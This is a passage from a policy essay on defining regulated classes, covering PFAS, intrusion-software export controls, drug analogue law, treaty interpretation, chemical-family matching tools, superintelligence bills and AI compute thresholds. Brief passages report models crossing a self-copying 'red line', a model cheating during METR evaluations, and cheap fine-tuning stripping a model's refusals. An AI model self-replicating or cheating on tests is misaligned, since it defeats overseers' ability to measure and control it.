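People disagree about p for PFAS, the fluorinated chemicals that the Stockholm Convention lists group by group, because they disagree about what counts as harm. In 2021 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, published a very wide definition of PFAS. With a few exceptions, it includes any chemical with at least one fully fluorinated carbon, either a CF3 group at the end of a chain or a CF2 group within it. This covers the stain repellents that made PFAS notorious, but also refrigerant gases, many pesticides, the non-stick coating PTFE and the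 antidepressant fluoxetine.

PubChem, a public database of chemicals, holds about seven million structures that fit the definition, but companies have made and used only several thousand of them, according to Sigmund, Venier and colleagues (2025) in *Scientists’ Statement on the Chemical Definition of PFASs*. For its reporting rule, the US Environmental Protection Agency uses a narrower definition that broadly requires two neighbouring fluorinated carbons. It found that companies had made or used at least 1,462 such chemicals in the United States since 2011. The narrower definition leaves out fluoxetine and trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), a small and extremely persistent acid that many refrigerants and pesticides break down into.

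Sigmund and 19 other scientists wrote their statement because the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which sets the rules for naming chemicals, had begun work on its own definition of PFAS. They feared that the new definition would exclude fluorinated gases, TFA or polymers, and that regulators would then weaken their rules. They suspected political or economic motives, though five of them disclosed that they had served as paid expert witnesses. By mid-July 2025, nearly 300 people from more than 40 countries had signed in support, according to Food Packaging Forum's *Scientists concerned over alternative PFAS definitions* (2025).

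*Comment on “Scientists’ Statement on the Chemical Definition of PFASs”* (2025) defends the IUPAC project, calling the concerns unfounded because IUPAC is not a regulator and its task groups do not recommend regulation. Sigmund, Venier and colleagues replied in the same journal with a *Rebuttal*. The comment is right about IUPAC's formal role, but the critics were worried because lawmakers often borrow scientific definitions.

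The statement proposes keeping the definition separate from the scope of any rule. Chemists would decide whether a substance is a PFAS from its structure alone, and each government would decide which PFAS to restrict and give reasons for any exemption. Canada already works this way, using the OECD definition but excluding fluoropolymers, which are plastics such as PTFE, from its current measures. A fluoropolymer escapes control whether the definition or an exemption leaves it out, but the choice affects who has to make the case. If the definition covers fluoropolymers, their makers must argue for an exemption and may have to do so again when it expires. Otherwise, anyone who wants to restrict them must first persuade a government to widen the class.

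Manufacturers have a case for fluoropolymers, arguing that the molecules are too large to enter living cells and too stable to break down in normal use, and that batteries, fuel cells and chip factories depend on them. The New Lede's *Alarm sounded over effort to redefine PFAS chemicals* (2025) reports that their role in clean energy is central to the dispute over the definition. Sigmund and colleagues acknowledge that some governments have exempted these polymers for lack of evidence that they are toxic during use. But making or disposing of the polymers could still cause harm. For decades, companies used PFOA to make PTFE, the coating on nonstick frying pans. PFOA escaped from the factories and polluted rivers, and the Stockholm Convention now lists it.

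All PFAS have a fluorinated part that is very hard to destroy. If that persistence counts as the harm, p is close to 100 per cent and a single class makes sense. If harm means toxicity to people or wildlife, p is unknown, because most PFAS have little or no toxicity data. The restriction that five European governments proposed in 2023 is based largely on persistence. It leaves out a small subgroup that breaks down completely, and it gives some uses, such as medical products, more time before the ban applies.

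The Commission and member states still have to act before the proposal becomes law, and its success will probably depend on its exemptions. C is small for a cosmetic with an easy substitute, so the break-even share is low, but C could be enormous for a pacemaker part with no substitute, even if both products contain the same chemical.

### Intrusion software

About forty countries coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2013 they added an entry to its control list aimed at companies that sold spying software to repressive governments.

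The entry defined "intrusion software" by what it does. A program qualified if its makers had designed it to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to either extract or alter data, or divert another program from its normal path so that the other program would run instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself, which could have made any infected laptop a controlled export.

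Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a program made in Berlin. To prove the flaw is serious, she writes a few lines of code that get past the program's protections and make it run her own instructions. Her code meets the definition of intrusion software. The explanation the German company needs to fix the flaw could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so she might need an export licence before warning the company.

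In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the entry and received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. Google said it could need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. HP dropped its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that autumn because of the legal uncertainty. The US government shelved its proposal and went back to the other members to renegotiate the entry.

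In December 2017 the members agreed on a correction. Technology no longer needs a licence when people exchange it to report a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or to respond to an attack. The members also narrowed the wording on tools to cover only those for generating, delivering, or commanding and controlling intrusion software, and exempted ordinary software updates. The United States adopted the corrected entry in October 2021, almost eight years after the original.

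The original wording went wrong because defenders and attackers write code that does the same things. No test of the code could have distinguished a report of a flaw from an attack tool, so the members had to add a purpose criterion. The value of p was probably tiny when counted by transactions, since security companies exchange flaws every day and few firms sell spyware to governments. The members corrected the wording because the security companies could foresee the burden and had lawyers to explain it. Patients who might have benefited from an unstudied relative of fentanyl can't send comments to a ministry, because they don't know who they are.

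### Exclusions, delisting and lighter duties

An exclusion removes known harmless members from a class and so raises p. In the invented class of 100 chemicals, exempting 40 harmless ones would leave 20 harmful chemicals out of 60, raising p from 20 to 33 per cent, still far below the 75 per cent needed for the criminal ban. Exclusions also depend on someone knowing about the harmless item and asking for it to be exempted, so they work well for a pesticide on sale or a bug report but much less well for a molecule that nobody has studied. Evaders can also exploit exclusions, which is why the Wassenaar members limited their exemption to people responsible for fixing the flaw or dealing with the attack.

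Delisting corrects mistakes after the entry takes effect, so its value depends on speed. Plaintiffs in a cannabis case documented that American petitions to reclassify a drug took about nine years on average. Federal agencies proposed a faster route for fentanyl-related substances. Throckmorton explained that the health department would consider up to four factors instead of eight, and the Justice Department would then have 90 days to remove a substance with little potential for abuse. Congress left this out of the 2025 Act, so the ordinary procedure remains. The Act's research provisions would do more good if their results could change a substance's status quickly. Another proposal in Congress would have let courts resentence people convicted over a substance that the government later moved to another schedule or removed.

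Lighter duties reduce C for every member, including those nobody has studied, so they are the best remedy when p is unknown. But they also prevent less harm. If a duty prevents a fraction e of the harm, the break-even share becomes C / (C + eH). Suppose declarations prevent a quarter of the damage in the invented class. The break-even share then rises from 10 to 31 per cent, and the full class fails because declarations would cost £8 million and prevent only £4.5 million of damage. With the 40 exclusions, declarations would cost £4 million and the class would just pass.

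## Are class definitions clear enough to punish people or bind states?

Entry 1.A.13 of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers about 300 billion Novichok molecules, and a chemist can tell from a drawing of a molecule whether the entry covers it. The American law on drug analogues is much harder to apply. In 1992, two chemists from the same government agency gave a court opposite answers about whether the law covered the same substance.

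The Novichok entry is broad, meaning it covers many items, whereas the analogue law is vague, meaning people can't work out which items it covers. The harms of overreach come from breadth. Vagueness does a different kind of harm, because people can't choose to obey a law when they can't tell what it forbids.

### Fair warning in two legal systems

American courts can refuse to apply a criminal law that is too unclear, a doctrine called void for vagueness. It comes from the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Under a Supreme Court test from 1926, a law fails if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning and disagree about how it applies. The doctrine is meant to give people fair warning and to keep police, prosecutors and juries from deciding case by case what the crime is.

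Judges normally decide whether a law is too vague by applying it to the facts of the case. In *United States v. Klecker*, a federal appeals court noted that defendants can challenge a criminal law as vague in all its applications only when it affects free speech. A court can therefore uphold a class definition for one substance and find it too vague for another.

In Europe the principle comes from Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids convicting anyone of an act that was not an offence when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights takes this to require that people can foresee what the law forbids. Its leading case on class definitions is *Cantoni v. France* (1996). French law allowed only pharmacists to sell medicinal products, which it defined by presentation and function instead of listing them. Michel Cantoni, a supermarket manager convicted of selling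 products such as vitamin C and antiseptics, argued that he could not have known they were medicines.

Cantoni lost his case. The court accepted that legislators often have to use general categories, and that such categories have grey areas. A definition is compatible with Article 7 if it is clear enough in the large majority of cases. People may also need legal advice, especially when running a business. French courts had already treated similar products as medicines, so Cantoni could have learned that he was at risk.

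Class definitions seem more likely to pass the European test, because a few doubtful items do not invalidate a category that is usually clear. An American defendant whose substance is one of the doubtful items has a better chance of challenging the definition successfully, at least in principle.

### "Substantially similar"

American drug law generally applies only to substances that Congress or the DEA has identified individually or as a class, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025). The Analogue Act of 1986 extends the law to unlisted drugs designed to resemble controlled ones. An analogue must have a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. It must also have a substantially similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. If the seller intends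 an analogue for human consumption, the law treats it as a Schedule I drug.

The requirement to meet both conditions depends on an "and" that is missing from the law. An earlier House bill had the word after the condition on structure, but Congress dropped it from the final text without explanation. Read literally, the final text would make any one of the conditions enough. Concentrated caffeine could count because it is a stimulant, and so could powdered sugar if a dealer called it cocaine. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado rejected that reading, and other federal courts have also required a similar structure.

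Damon Forbes and his co-defendants were charged with distributing alpha-ethyltryptamine, or AET. The drug company Upjohn had sold it as an antidepressant around 1960 and withdrawn it because of toxic side effects. By 1992 AET was not in any schedule, and two chemical manufacturers sold it freely. The defendants had allegedly bought theirs by post from one of them. Prosecutors said AET was an analogue of two hallucinogens, DMT and DET.

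AET and DMT contain the same atoms, C12H16N2, in different arrangements. Both are built on a core called tryptamine, which has a nitrogen atom at the end of a side chain. DMT has two one-carbon groups on that nitrogen, while AET has one two-carbon group on the side chain itself. Frank Sapienza, a DEA chemist, thought the structures were substantially similar because of the shared core and some similarity in effect. His colleague Roger Ely disagreed because the nitrogen is bonded to one carbon in AET but three in DMT. Sapienza conceded that reputable scientists disagreed even about the method of comparison.

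The same prosecutors' office had declined to charge Forbes over AET in 1990, relying on Ely's view, and Forbes had obtained a copy of Ely's report. The judge dismissed the case. He contrasted it with a ruling that the term "cocaine base" was not too vague, because chemists generally agreed on its meaning. A defendant could have looked up that meaning, but not whether AET was an analogue. The judge also found the prosecution arbitrary, since only the prosecutors and their choice of chemist had changed since 1990.

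The Analogue Act survived *Forbes*. The judge limited his ruling to what he called the unique facts of the case, and other courts have upheld the Act for other substances. In *Klecker*, the appeals court rejected a challenge over a drug known as Foxy. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit quotes a trial judge who refused to dismiss a case about GBL, a chemical that the body quickly turns into the drug GHB. He thought nobody would swallow GBL except to get the GHB.

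This narrow reading of *Forbes* is sensible. Any defendant with money can find an expert who disagrees with the government's, so disagreement alone can't make a law void. In *Forbes*, the disagreement was inside the government and was about how to make the comparison.

The government eventually responded by naming the drug. In 1993 the DEA used its emergency powers to control AET, calling it an imminent hazard to public safety in a notice reproduced by Erowid, a website about drugs. That settled the status of AET but created new doubt about drugs similar to it. By the time of the trial-court ruling in the Eastern District of Virginia's *United States v. Klecker* (2002), prosecutors were treating another drug, AMT, as an analogue of AET. Because the Analogue Act refers to the schedules, each drug that officials add to them also extends the class of analogues.

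### What the accused must know

The judge in *Forbes* believed the Analogue Act did not require a defendant to know about a drug's similarity to a controlled one. The Supreme Court disagreed in the case of a man who sold "bath salts", a street name for certain synthetic stimulants. According to SCOTUSblog's *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Court unanimously held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew he was dealing with a regulated substance.

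Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS clarifies the knowledge requirement applicable to prosecutions* (2015) describes two ways to prove a defendant's knowledge. Prosecutors can show that he knew the substance was controlled, under either the ordinary drug law or the Analogue Act. Or they can show that he knew the features that make it an analogue. A courier who thinks he is carrying harmless plant food is therefore not guilty, but a seller who knows the molecule and its effects can be guilty even if he believes it is legal.

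The ruling protects people who are mistaken about what they are selling, but it does much less for someone in Forbes's position. Suppose prosecutors can prove that a seller knew his powder was AET and knew its structure and effects. He still wouldn't have known whether the structure was "substantially similar" to that of DMT, because the experts don't know either. A knowledge requirement makes a vague law fairer, but it doesn't change what the law covers or make its coverage clearer.

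Named entries can also fail to give warning. The American schedules list cathinone but not khat, the plant that contains it. Daahir Caseer, prosecuted over khat, argued that the schedules had not warned him that it was illegal. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit (2005) accepted that this omission threatened due process, but held that the knowledge requirement removed the problem. It then reversed his conviction because the evidence did not show that he had the required knowledge. The requirement made a difference here because the schedules left out a fact about the plant, which Caseer might or might not have known.

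### Nitrous oxide in the English courts

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act bans supplying almost anything that affects the mind. This looks vaguer than a structural definition, but the first serious dispute was about an exemption. The Act does not apply to medicinal products, and hospitals use nitrous oxide as an anaesthetic. In the summer of 2017, two trials collapsed after defendants argued that the gas was therefore exempt.

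The Court of Appeal settled the point later that year in *R v Chapman*. The definition of a medicinal product comes from European law and is based on the one Cantoni had challenged. The judges held that doctors' use of nitrous oxide does not make it a medicine in every context. The canisters in these cases were for recreational use, with no benefit to health, so the exemption did not apply and the convictions stood.

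Under the Act, a psychoactive effect has to come from stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. In *R v Rochester* (2018), the defence relied on a distinction between direct and indirect action on that system, but the court held that either is enough.

Both rulings made the definition clearer for everyone who came later, but the defendants in the first cases were prosecuted before it had been clarified. European human rights law lets courts develop the meaning of an offence gradually, provided that the result is consistent with the essence of the offence and reasonably foreseeable. People selling balloons of laughing gas at a festival would find it hard to claim they were surprised, but someone selling a herbal product with a mild effect that nobody had tested would have a stronger complaint.

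### Who interprets a treaty entry

States have no equivalent of the vagueness doctrine. A government can refuse to join a treaty, or opt out of a new listing where the treaty allows it, but it can't ask a court to strike out an entry it finds unclear. Once bound, it may have duties concerning items that did not exist when it agreed.

Whether this undermines consent depends on how exact the entry is. A new molecule that fits entry 1.A.13 is covered without any decision to extend the treaty, because governments accepted the formula in 2019 and a molecule either fits it or doesn't. But a treaty body has to use judgement to decide that a fluorinated compound "may transform" into a listed acid, and a government could reasonably have reached a different answer. The Netherlands' 1999 complaint about Spain's plan to control drugs with similar effects is strongest against entries of this kind.

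The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the usual rules for interpreting treaties. Readers give words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They also consider later agreements between the parties about interpretation, and later practice that shows such agreement. An amendment generally binds only the states that accept it, so a majority that wants to extend an entry quickly has a reason to call its decision an interpretation.

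In a 2014 case about Japanese whaling in the Antarctic, Australia relied on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission to interpret the whaling convention. The International Court of Justice declined to treat resolutions adopted without Japan's support as an agreement among the parties on its interpretation.

A similar problem arose under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In December 2021 its members voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, to adopt an understanding that this permission does not cover spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as relatives of fentanyl. Russia voted against it. Supporters presented the understanding as a reading of the existing text. Under the reasoning in the whaling case, the ten opponents have a good argument that the vote did not bind them to that reading, although it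 may still be correct.

Letting each party interpret its own duties avoids the consent problem but weakens the entry. The AI company Anthropic, for example, had promised stronger precautions for any model that could "significantly help" certain groups make and use chemical or biological weapons. According to *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot* (Bello, 2026), the company acknowledged in April 2026 that a new model met this wording "under a very literal reading". It argued that the model did not pose the level of risk the wording was meant to capture, and in May it rewrote the threshold. Anthropic may have been right about the risk, but because it had set, interpreted and changed the threshold itself, outsiders had little way to tell whether it was correcting the wording or weakening its commitment.

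### Guidance and advance rulings

The usual reply to the vagueness objection is that officials can explain a definition before anyone has to rely on it. The European Commission did this when it told AI companies whose models fall below the training-compute threshold that they need not comply unless it designates those models. American exporters can ask the Commerce Department to classify a product before they ship it. Under a treaty, governments could agree on guidance by consensus and let a technical body rule on individual items, which would answer much of the objection about consent.

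A ruling is useful only if people can safely act on it. Forbes knew that a prosecutor had considered his conduct and declined to charge him, but the same office charged him two years later. The law could prevent this by protecting anyone who acts on a published ruling before the authority withdraws it. Other countries would have to recognize the protection too, or a company cleared in one country could still be prosecuted in another.

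Rulings also take time, and a person who asks for one has to reveal the product. A chemical company may accept that, but the maker of a new street drug won't. If most items need a ruling, the class loses its speed advantage over a list of names, because each item has to wait for a decision. Advance rulings therefore suit definitions that are clear for most items and doubtful for a few, which is roughly the condition the European court set in *Cantoni*.

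### Two meanings of superintelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) page lists as an executive order. News reports said that it simply gave AI a new name. The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, confirms this, since section 3 defines "Super Intelligence" as the technologies and systems that an existing statute calls "artificial intelligence".

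That statute, in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. A spam filter predicts whether a message is junk, so the American government's term for it is now "super intelligence". The definition is extremely broad but not especially vague. People might argue about whether it covers a spreadsheet that forecasts sales, but not about most software that anyone would call AI.

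The order's breadth does little direct harm, because the order imposes no duties or penalties on private parties, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new statutory definition. Only Congress can adopt one, but doing so could change the reach of every law that relies on the present definition.

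Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that is smarter than humans across the board. Washington has been urging its partners to adopt a new usage that counts every AI system. Bello objects that the word could then no longer mark the point at which closer checks should begin. A treaty banning "superintelligence" would need its own definition. Otherwise, one party could take the ban to cover all AI, while another took it to cover nothing yet built.

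Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that uses the word in roughly the researchers' sense. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a different version, which requires the AI to exceed human performance "across most domains".

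These versions differ greatly. A prosecutor could argue that today's best models already match people across a broad range of tasks, such as mathematics, programming and translation, but would find it much harder to show that they exceed people in most domains, and there is no agreed list of domains to count. Both versions leave open whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Developing such a system could bring up to 20 years in prison, so a court might well see the same faults here as in *Forbes*. Researchers have already disagreed over a similar question. Bello reports that a team at Fudan University found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" for copying themselves, while Shanghai AI Laboratory tested the same models and found they had not.

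The bill reportedly also contains a numerical threshold. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that the bill's temporary pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, but this is a single news article.

| Wording | What it covers today | How clear is the boundary? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Super intelligence" in the executive order | Almost all AI, including spam filters | Clear for most systems | Federal agencies change their vocabulary |
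| More than 10^25 operations, as reported for the bill | Large models | Clear except close to the number | A pause until federal rules are in place, with up to 20 years in prison |
| AI that exceeds human performance across most domains | Probably nothing yet | Unclear | A permanent ban, with up to 20 years in prison |

The 10^25 threshold also has a grey area, but a small one. If a developer's estimate of its compute may be wrong by 30 per cent in either direction, only models whose true figure is between about 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25 could end up on the wrong side. A developer planning a run of 10^24 or 10^26 operations knows before it starts which side it will be on. The threshold therefore gives fair warning even if it is a poor guide to danger.

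Sanders and Casar propose the same maximum sentence for breaking the pause as for breaking the ban, although the wording of the ban is far less certain. One way to make the ban fairer would be to have officials decide which systems fit the broad description, and to punish people only after a decision names the system. A developer could then contest the decision without risking prison, and would know from the date of the decision what it had to stop doing. The DEA treated AET in much the same way once the agency had named it. The drawback is that no one would face a criminal penalty over a dangerous system until officials had found it and made their decision.

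## Deciding whether a particular item falls inside a class

If people could be punished only over AI systems that officials had named, developers would have fair warning, but officials would still have to decide which systems fit the description. Chemists have a settled procedure for such decisions, but for AI, officials would first have to agree on what counts as one model.

### Matching a molecule to a family

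Entry 2.B.11 in the OPCW's Annex on Chemicals describes a family of nerve agent precursors. Each has a nitrogen atom attached to a two-carbon chain that ends in a hydroxyl group (an oxygen and a hydrogen). The nitrogen carries two more groups, each of which must be methyl, ethyl or one of the two forms of propyl. The entry exempts the member with two methyl groups and the one with two ethyl groups, both of which have ordinary industrial uses.

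To decide whether a chemical falls inside the class, a chemist draws its structure and looks for the core. If the core is there, she compares each of the two groups with those the definition allows, then checks the exemptions.

| Groups on the nitrogen | End of the chain | Does entry 2.B.11 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Methyl and ethyl | Hydroxyl | Yes |
| Ethyl and ethyl | Hydroxyl | No, because it is exempt |
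| Ethyl and butyl | Hydroxyl | No, because butyl has four carbons |
| Ethyl and hydrogen | Hydroxyl | No, because hydrogen is not a permitted group |
| Ethyl and ethyl | Chlorine | No, because the core is different, but entry 2.B.10 covers it |

The last row shows why the chemist must repeat the test for every entry that might apply. The four permitted groups can form ten pairs, and the exemptions remove two, so the family has eight members, not counting salts and other variants.

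The test works without anyone knowing the size of the family, so specialists who give very different figures for it would still agree about whether a given molecule belongs. For entry 1.A.1, the sarin and soman family, Koester, Alfaro and colleagues (2026), in *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals*, refer to hundreds of chemicals, while Costanzi and colleagues give more than two million. "Hundreds" is too low, since the wording allows 3,516 combinations even without rings. The higher figure probably includes rings and mirror-image forms.

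### Chemicals without a number

A customs officer usually has a chemical's name or CAS number, not a drawing of its structure, and unreported members of a chemical family have no CAS number. According to NACWC, the OPCW creates its own keys for chemicals that lack a CAS number, but only after a government has declared them.

A known chemical can have several registry numbers. Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt (2020), in *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare Agents*, searched for one precursor of VX and found nine registry entries, including salts and versions containing rarer isotopes (forms of an atom with a different number of neutrons). Any of the nine could serve as an ingredient, but an officer checking only one number would miss the other eight.

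A structural identifier avoids much of this trouble. It is a line of text that records which atoms a molecule contains and how they connect, so a computer can rebuild the structure from it. Costanzi and colleagues want manufacturers to print these identifiers on the safety data sheets that already accompany hazardous chemicals.

### The matching software

Costanzi's group and the Stimson Center, an American research institute, built a prototype called the Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT). An officer enters a name, a registry number or a structural identifier, and the software converts it into a structure. It then standardises the structure, so that a salt or an isotope-labelled version matches its parent chemical, and compares the result with eight control lists.

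The database stores the core and variable positions of each family. *Representation of Markush structures* (Csepregi, Máté and colleagues, 2011) describes how software can search a family stored this way without writing out every member. The OPCW's own database lists known members one by one, so a newly made chemical would be missing from it. When the developers entered the VX precursor, the NCCT found it on three lists within seconds, once as a member of a family and twice by name.

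A Canadian emergency team used the tool on a laptop during a simulated chemical incident in 2022, according to Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT) Moves to Field Testing*. The developers also tested it with Canada's border agency, according to Stimson Center's *Cheminformatics* page. Stimson Center's *Software Tools for Strategic Chemical Trade Control Enforcement* (2024) adds that they tried it on anonymized data from randomly selected customs declarations.

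Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023) reports that the tool gave quick answers "under the right circumstances" but that frontline officers could not use it directly. It could not pick out the chemical from the other text on a declaration or process several chemicals at once. It also failed to convert some names and numbers into structures, so the testers had to look them up in other databases. The paper gives no rate of false or missed matches, which a customs service would need before relying on the tool.

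Customs and trade officials from 13 countries attended Stimson's workshops in 2024. Participants wanted affordable software that worked offline and checked chemicals as soon as a shipper submitted the documents. Such software also needs experts to maintain its database. *EPA's DSSTox database*, a history of an American government chemical database, describes entering whole categories of chemicals as labour-intensive work for skilled curators. A mistake in one category would affect every search that used it.

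### Finding out what is in the drum

The software can check only the chemical that someone enters, so it doesn't help if the label on a drum is false. In that case, a laboratory has to identify the contents. Koester and colleagues describe how this identification nearly went wrong at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California.

A laboratory was taking one of the tests that the OPCW sets for the laboratories it relies on. An instrument broke the molecules in a sample into fragments and compared the pattern with a standard library. The best match for one chemical was 2-hydroxyethyl vinyl sulfone, with a stated probability of 85 per cent. The chemists made some of that compound to check, and its pattern was different, so the library entry was wrong.

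The unknown chemical contained the same atoms arranged in a ring. The team also made the ring-shaped compound, and it matched the sample in several kinds of test. This compound is a breakdown product of mustard gas, so in a real inspection the library match could have hidden evidence of a chemical weapon. The laboratory would also have lost its OPCW status if it had reported that match.

The OPCW maintains a reference library to support this work. Under the procedure in the OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Scheduled Chemicals* (2025), a group of specialists evaluates new data and the Executive Council, made up of governments, approves them. Governments therefore have a say in the evidence used to identify a sample, but they approve it before anyone knows which country it will be used against.

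### A mixture and a genome

A laboratory can make a reference sample of a single chemical, but medium-chain chlorinated paraffins have more than 100,000 possible structures. Many of them pass through the instrument at almost the same time, so the chemist sees a broad hump instead of separate peaks. She has to compare the whole hump with a reference mixture, but the instrument may respond more strongly to molecules with more chlorine.

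Suppose a product contains 4 per cent of the controlled molecules, above the Stockholm Convention's 3 per cent limit. A laboratory tests it against a reference mixture that contains more chlorine, and the instrument responds to the product only 60 per cent as strongly as to the mixture. The laboratory therefore reports 2.4 per cent, and the product appears to be lawful. A second laboratory with a closer reference mixture reports 4 per cent. Both have read the treaty correctly, but their reference mixtures differ. This is a good reason to let manufacturers report the chain lengths in their feedstock, as the treaty decision does, although an importer may not have that information.

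Scientists may know a pathogen's exact genetic sequence and still be unable to judge how dangerous it is. The United States keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that laboratories need permission to hold. In 2010 a committee of the US National Academies considered whether officials could define the list by genetic sequence. It found that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease or spread, and it did not expect this to change in the foreseeable future. Those properties depend on many genes acting together and on the host.

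The committee thought a narrower test was feasible, in which software would compare a sequence with those of listed agents. That could identify a close copy of a known virus, but not the danger of an organism with unfamiliar genes. Prediction has improved since 2010, especially for single proteins, so the finding may be weaker now. It still explains why entry 2.B.11 is so much easier to apply. The chemist only has to identify the molecule, because governments decided in advance to treat everything with that structure as a concern.

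### When two AI models are one item

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. A treaty that named only one of them would appear to leave the other uncontrolled, much as listing a chemical by its CAS number leaves out its salt.

Whether the two products should count as one item depends on which danger a government is worried about. If it is worried about theft of the weights, it should treat them as one, because a thief who removed the safeguards would have the same model either way. If it is worried about what customers can do through Anthropic's service, the safeguards matter and the products may need different rules. The EU's practice of grouping versions from the same large pre-training run fits the first concern better than the second.

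A developer could identify the weights more exactly with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. Matching fingerprints prove that two files are identical, but changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint. So does storing the weights with fewer digits, which companies do to make models cheaper to run. A different fingerprint therefore doesn't show that the model is different in any useful sense.

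Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so an inspector with both files could often recognise a fine-tuned copy. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes legally responsible for the modified version, as its provider, if the modification took more than one-third of the compute used to train the original.

Heron, the invented model, was trained with 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, one-third of which is 3.4 × 10^24. A hospital group that fine-tunes Heron on medical records with 5 × 10^21 FLOP uses about 0.05 per cent of the original compute, so it does not become the provider of a new model.

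If the hospital group can't find out or estimate Heron's compute, it uses one-third of the relevant legal threshold as the cutoff instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original is a model with systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. The substitute makes little difference for Heron, but for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP it is a tenth of the cutoff based on its actual compute. Customers can therefore become responsible for a model only because its developer kept the compute secret.

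The rule spares small companies from taking on a large developer's duties, and the Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would reach the threshold. But a modification that uses little compute can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. The modified copy may then be far more dangerous than the original, even though the modification falls far below the one-third threshold.

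Distillation creates a harder case. A developer trains a new "student" model on the answers of an existing "teacher", so the student can acquire some of the teacher's abilities without sharing any of its weights. Suppose Heron, with 150 billion parameters, writes one trillion tokens of training text for a student with 8 billion parameters. By the usual rules of thumb, generating text takes two operations per parameter per token and training takes six:

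Writing the text: 2 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 3 × 10^23 FLOP

Training the student: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP

The total is about 3.5 × 10^23, or 3 per cent of Heron's compute, even though most of it comes from running the teacher. This puts the student far below the systemic-risk threshold. The student also isn't a modified copy in the ordinary sense, so an inspector comparing weights would find no match. To show where its abilities came from, investigators would need training records, or logs of someone collecting answers from Heron in bulk.

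### Counting compute from outside

The EU total for a model such as Heron includes only the compute that a developer uses to improve the model before release. It excludes compute used to test the finished model or to answer questions after release.

A developer can work out a model's total training compute from its own records, but an outsider usually can't, because the leading developers generally don't publish parameter counts, amounts of training data or hardware use for their closed models of 2026. Even a known parameter count may mislead, because many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from many attempts at a problem, adds more uncertainty because the compute depends on the number and length of those attempts.

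Estimating from hardware is also difficult. Suppose a journalist learns that Heron's main training run took 6.25 million chip-hours on chips that can perform 10^15 operations per second. She still doesn't know how much of that time the chips spent waiting for data.

| Share of the chips' maximum speed achieved | Estimated compute |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6.75 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 40% (the true figure) | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
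| 50% | 1.125 × 10^25 FLOP |

All three percentages are plausible, and the last would put the main run alone above the EU threshold. She also doesn't know about the fine-tuning and generated data, which bring the true total to 1.03 × 10^25. A regulator could check the total in the developer's records, but a rival government without access to them might never be sure whether the model is over the threshold.

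### One model, several scores

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out how unfamiliar environments operate. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. If a treaty covered models that scored at least 80 per cent on this test, whether it covered Astra would depend on which software the testers used.

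The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the fair score for comparing the model with others, because the standard software is the same for all of them. For a safety rule, however, the higher score is better evidence of what people could do with the model, because they can choose the software that makes it most capable.

EU law distinguishes a model from the system around it, but the European Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates models with systemic risk. Officials can therefore consider what a model does with other software, though they would have to decide how much help to give the model in a test.

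Scoring can matter even more than software. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

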